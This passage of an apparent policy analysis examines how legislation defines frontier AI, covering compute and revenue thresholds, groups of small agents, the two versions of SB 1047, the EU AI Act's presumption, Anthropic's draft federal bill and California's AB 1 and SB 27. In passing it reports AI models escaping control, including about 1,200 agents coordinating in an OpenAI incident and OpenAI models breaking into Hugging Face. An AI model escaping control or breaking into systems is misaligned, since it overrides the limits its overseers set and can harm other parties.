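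Groups of agents are harder to assess because they can do things that one agent almost never could, and testing a single agent would not reveal this. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent succeeds at each step 20% of the time. One agent that gets a single attempt at each step will finish the job about once in ten million tries. Now suppose 50 agents attempt every step and share any solution that works. If their attempts are independent and they can recognise a success, the group will finish the job more than 99.9% of the time, because at least one agent will almost always solve each step.

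AI agents have already coordinated on a large scale. About 1,200 acted together in the July incident at OpenAI, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

Compute thresholds apply to each model separately, not to groups of models. A company could train 50 specialised models with 5 × 10²⁴ operations each and connect them. Together, their training would use 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but each model would be below even the EU's threshold. California's law defines an AI model as a "machine-based system", so the state could try to treat the whole group as one model. That argument would be weak, because the threshold refers to the computing power used to train a model, and nobody trained the group as a unit.

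The EU's code of practice partly addresses agents. Providers that have signed it must update their risk reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools or more inference compute. But this duty applies only to models that already count as posing systemic risk. A company that gave the same tools to a group of small models would have no such duty.

### Overlaps and gaps

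The table sorts the cases by whether someone has specific duties under each set of rules. General laws on negligence, fraud and other crimes apply to all of them.

| System | Frontier rules | Rules on use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in a hiring tool | The model's developer | The employer, and in some places the tool's maker | Overlap |
| Unreleased frontier model that moderates users' posts | The developer | The developer, under data protection and platform laws | Overlap |
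| Unreleased model that escapes during a test | The developer, but often no duty to report unless someone is hurt | Nobody | Gap |
| Old frontier model still on sale | The developer, though perhaps not indefinitely in the EU | Whoever uses it for a listed purpose | Overlap |
| Biological design tool | Nobody | Usually nobody | Gap |
| Open-weight frontier model with its safeguards removed | The original developer, for its own version only | Only people who use it for a listed purpose | Gap |
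| Agents built from small models | Nobody | Only people who use them for a listed purpose | Gap |

Two sets of rules can work for the same system if each party tells the others what it knows. An employer that finds a pattern of unfair rejections should report it to the start-up, and the start-up should tell Anthropic if the fault is in Fable, since other companies' products may have the same fault. The main danger is that each company assumes another has done the checking. Where neither set of rules applies, nobody has a specific duty to check, and a victim who sues afterwards may have to prove what went wrong inside a system that someone else controls.

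## Can criteria be combined and kept up to date?

A lawmaker who worries about the gaps in one test can add a second. The law will miss fewer dangerous models if it covers any model that meets either test, but it will spare more harmless ones if it covers only models that meet both.

Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and each of two tests flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Either test alone would cover 8 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones. If the tests' errors are independent, a rule that joins them with "or" would cover between 9 and 10 dangerous models and about 17 harmless ones. A rule that joins them with "and" would cover about 6 dangerous models and 1 harmless one.

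Criteria are rarely independent in practice. Training compute and training cost go up together, so at any given time a law that uses both covers nearly the same models as a law that uses one. Over several years, a compute threshold and a cost threshold that once matched can end up covering very different models, because chips get cheaper.

### The two versions of SB 1047

In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer if the developer could reasonably expect it to do as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations *in 2024*. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the second clause was meant to keep the law up to date as training became more efficient. The clause was awkward because, by Epoch AI's estimates, no company released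 a model that large in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their planned models with one that nobody could test.

Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the clause on performance and instead covered a model only if training it both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, at the average market price of renting the computing power. The cost condition made no difference in the short term, because a training run that large already cost that much.

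The two versions would have diverged quickly. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024, each dollar buys 49% more computing every year, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. By 2028, $100 million would buy about 4.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and the final version would exempt every model trained with less. Matching the 2024 standard of performance would take only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the May version would cover every model trained with more. The two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 400, and both seem wrong. The May version would cover models that cost about $250,000 to train, while the final version would exempt models far more capable than any that existed when legislators wrote it.

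The final version also let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold. In practice, the agency could only have reduced the number of new models covered, by raising the compute threshold. Lowering it would have added none, because by 2027 any newly trained model that cost $100 million would already be well above 10²⁶ operations.

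### A presumption that either side can challenge

The EU AI Act combines two tests, and a model needs to meet only one. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Exceeding the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, whereas California's threshold is conclusive.

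A presumption determines who has to make the argument. The provider of a model above the threshold has to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, as Google could try to do for its video generator Veo 3. If a model falls below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for including it, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. DeepSeek-R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, would have been a natural candidate for inclusion when it was new.

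The first kind of correction is much more likely than the second. A provider above the line has a financial reason to speak up and holds all the evidence, whereas a provider below it has a strong incentive to keep quiet. The act still covers a model with high-impact capabilities however little compute went into it, but the Commission's small evaluation unit would have to find such a model itself. That would be especially hard if the company used the model only internally.

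### Compute first, then tests

A rule can also apply criteria in sequence. Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer proposed in 2024 using compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to choose which to restrict.

The main attraction of testing only models above a compute threshold is the lower cost. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 40 of them above the threshold, and thorough tests cost $500,000 per model. Testing every model would cost $500 million, and testing the 40 would cost $20 million. But if 10 of the 1,000 models are dangerous and only 8 of those are above the threshold, testing only the 40 would miss the other two. If the tests detect 90% of the dangerous models they are used on, they would find about 7 of the 10.

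A two-stage system therefore joins its criteria with "and", so a model that misses the first stage escapes the second. The remedy is to use "or" within the first stage, so that meeting any one of several criteria is enough. Transformer's article suggests also testing models that cost a certain amount or that have similar abilities to those above the threshold, though it admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". The compromise seems worthwhile, because a harmless model caught by the wider first stage only has to go through some tests, while one caught by the second may lose its customers. It therefore makes sense to keep the first stage broad and the second strict.

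The article's plan for keeping the threshold current looks weaker now. It proposed a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected for GPT-5. If the models above it proved harmless, regulators would raise it and wait for the next generation. This assumes that each generation uses more compute than the last, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than GPT-4.5. Once regulators had raised the threshold, it could miss a dangerous model that a more efficient developer trained with less compute.

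Someone also has to decide what the test results mean. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model directly. Anthropic wrote a rival draft for members of Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that independent evaluators would check companies' models under that draft, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block one. The risk would have to be imminent and as severe as a "catastrophic risk" under California's law, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping control.

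The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

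Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency and to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards. His position is the stronger one for an open-weight release, because a court order comes too late once people have downloaded the parameters. A few days in court would usually matter less for a model that stays on its developer's computers.

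### Five systems and five tests

The table applies five tests to hypothetical systems. Under California's double test, the heaviest duties fall on developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million. A model meets the capability test if it could substantially help someone hack computers or make a biological weapon.

| System | EU presumption (10²⁵) | California's double test | $1 billion of research spending | Capability test | Hiring-and-credit rule |
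|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's flagship, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and very good at hacking. The laboratory earns $20 billion and spends $10 billion on research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone uses it for hiring or credit |
| The same laboratory's small model, distilled from the flagship. It took 2 × 10²⁴ operations and hacks nearly as well | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if someone uses it for hiring or credit |
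| A start-up's model, now in training, which has passed 10²⁶ operations. The start-up has no revenue and spends $600 million on research | Yes | No | No | Not until someone can test it | Not yet |
| A small company's biological design tool, trained with 2 × 10²³ operations, which could help make a pathogen more dangerous | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A bank's credit model, trained on an ordinary server. The bank earns $30 billion | No | No | No | No | Yes |

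A law that joined the first four tests with "and" would cover only the flagship, the system regulators were least likely to overlook. It would cover all five systems if it instead joined the EU presumption, the capability test and the hiring-and-credit rule with "or".

The capability test covers three of the five, more than any other column, but only if someone runs it. A research-spending rule would cover the small model through its developer, and could require the developer to test everything it makes. Nothing in the other columns would lead anyone to test the biological tool. President Biden's 2023 order addressed that problem by adding its lower threshold of 10²³ operations as an alternative criterion for biological models. A similar clause would cover the biological tool in the table but not the bank.

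Putting all of this into one long definition of frontier AI would be a mistake. The bank has no reason to protect its credit model from foreign spies, and duties about loan refusals are irrelevant to the biological tool. The "or" works better between separate rules, each with duties that suit the systems it covers.

### The supercomputer precedent

Even a good combination can go out of date. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. (The thresholds in AI laws count total operations, not speed.) Ordinary commercial computers soon became so fast that the definition no longer made sense, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American computer makers. Eventually MTOPS itself stopped being a useful measure, and for several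 years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

The number and the unit failed separately, and an official who can change only the number can't fix the unit. AI laws face both problems, because more efficient training makes the number wrong, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning make training compute a worse unit. The final version of SB 1047 would have let its agency change only the number.

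Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the rule's purpose. Maldonado argues that the legal definition should move with the frontier. A rule meant to keep governments informed about the newest models needs a threshold that rises as training runs grow, or it will cover more and more old and ordinary models. But a rule meant to catch a particular dangerous ability needs a threshold that falls, because the ability takes less compute to reach every year. A law with both aims would need two thresholds, or one threshold and a separate test of ability.

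A legislature could write a schedule into the law, such as a threshold that falls by two thirds every year. But estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient differ so widely that the schedule would be a guess, and someone would still need the power to correct it.

### Statutes, agency rules and delegated acts

In the United States, either a legislature or an agency can write the definition. A statute has to get past more people who can block it than an agency rule does, and legislators have less time and expertise to spend on any one subject. But a statute has more democratic legitimacy, and companies have fewer grounds for challenging it in court. Statutes can sometimes be changed quickly, as when New York rewrote the definitions in its RAISE Act in March 2026, before the law had taken effect.

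A federal agency that wants to change a rule normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them, publish the final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that it takes several months to several years to reach the final rule. White House review typically adds several more months for economically important rules. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department waived a 30-day wait in October 2023, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process in advance or give the agency a deadline.

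The EU's approach falls between the two. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by a *delegated act* when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act changes a detail of a law without new legislation, although the European Parliament or the Council can block it by objecting. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way, so unlike the agency in SB 1047, it has some power over what is measured as well as the threshold number.

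American agencies have had less freedom to interpret unclear laws since 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Until then, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Now judges decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

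A dispute about electric motors shows the difference. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department said the term included motors up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today the court would decide which reading was better, and the manufacturers would have a stronger chance.

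Suppose Congress passed a law with the "similar performance" clause from the May 2024 version of SB 1047, and an agency announced that in 2028 the clause meant 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer just above that line could sue, and the agency could no longer count on the court deferring to its interpretation. Congress can prevent this by explicitly directing the agency to define the term and update it. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department such an instruction, and according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a statute that did the same would probably be safe.

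However, the instruction has to be wide enough to let the agency change measures. If Congress authorises an agency only to adjust a compute figure, the agency may have no power to use anything else if compute stops being a good measure. But a very wide instruction lets unelected officials choose which companies to regulate, and courts may rule that Congress has handed over a decision it should have made itself. The safest statute would probably state its purpose, list several measures the agency may use, and allow the agency to replace them.

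*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it does not bind California's courts when they interpret state law, and it has no effect in Europe.

### The argument over 10²⁵

The Commission has had the power to change its threshold all along, but has been slow to decide whether to use it. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebuttal. By April 2026 the Commission still had not decided, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

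The case for raising the threshold is that 10²⁵ operations no longer identifies the most advanced models. But McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute strengthened the case against. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the Commission would have to designate them one at a time. A better way to help the smaller European companies would be to keep the current threshold and create a simple procedure for exempting models that have fallen well behind the frontier.

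Anthropic's draft bill uses the same number, treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on 30 November that the leading models used roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the threshold, and argued that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

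The comparison with 10²⁷ does not fit Anthropic's own models well. Most of those it released in 2026 were below 10²⁶ operations, if they were above 10²⁵ at all, so a line near 10²⁷ would have exempted them. Sacks's use of the word "eventually" is better supported. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, renting enough of them for 10²⁵ operations will cost about $640,000 in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. A line at 10²⁵ therefore needs either an additional test of the developer's size or a reliable way to move it.

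Cimino, speaking for Anthropic, said the draft put the company's policy ideas into legal language and that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. He thought it was probably time to revisit the risk thresholds the draft took from California law, and he promised changes to its wording on state laws.

Hashim criticizes the same draft as too rigid. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and since it would also override the states' frontier laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Both criticisms can be right, because a law can cover too many companies and still be too hard to strengthen.

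### California's review and its new bills

The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due on 1 January 2027, and the official register, State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, already lists a due date for every year up to 2039. The department can only recommend, so any change still needs a new statute.

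Under California's act, the department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and match a federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. It must also consider the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and public bodies. It should prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training or releasing a model and that outsiders can verify.

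Compute and revenue fit these preferences better than tests of ability, which come late and are complicated. But the law also says that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer ensures this. He made the disclosure six months after the department stopped accepting public comments, but the department must still take account of recent evidence. The obvious compromise is to lower the compute threshold, which would cover more frontier models and could be applied as early and as simply as the present one.

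Legislators have not waited for the report. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. It would change both halves of California's double test:

- The threshold for a frontier model would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports.
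- A "large" developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The present test is revenue above $500 million.

In the table of five systems, the start-up would now have the heaviest duties, because it spends $600 million on research. That corrects the main fault of a revenue test. The new compute line would also cover Claude models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. It would still not cover the distilled model, DeepSeek-V3, the biological tool or the bank's credit model.

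AB 1 would cover more incidents as well as more companies. Developers would have to report a loss of control like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They would normally have 24 hours to report it, but only one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers.

Sacks's objection also applies to AB 1, which has the same compute threshold, but the bill partly addresses it. A start-up that crossed 10²⁵ operations on a research budget of a few million dollars would have some duties, but not the heaviest ones.

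Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on the same day. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, it would instead require large frontier developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers. It would also cap the computing power used to build more capable systems, so the law would limit compute as well as use it to decide which developers are covered.

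Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. If the final text covered a fixed number of laboratories, nobody would have to update that part of the definition, because the group would change as companies overtook one another. But a company might not know in advance whether it would be in the top five, a factor the Department of Technology has to consider. The sixth laboratory would also be exempt, even if it was only a week behind the fifth.
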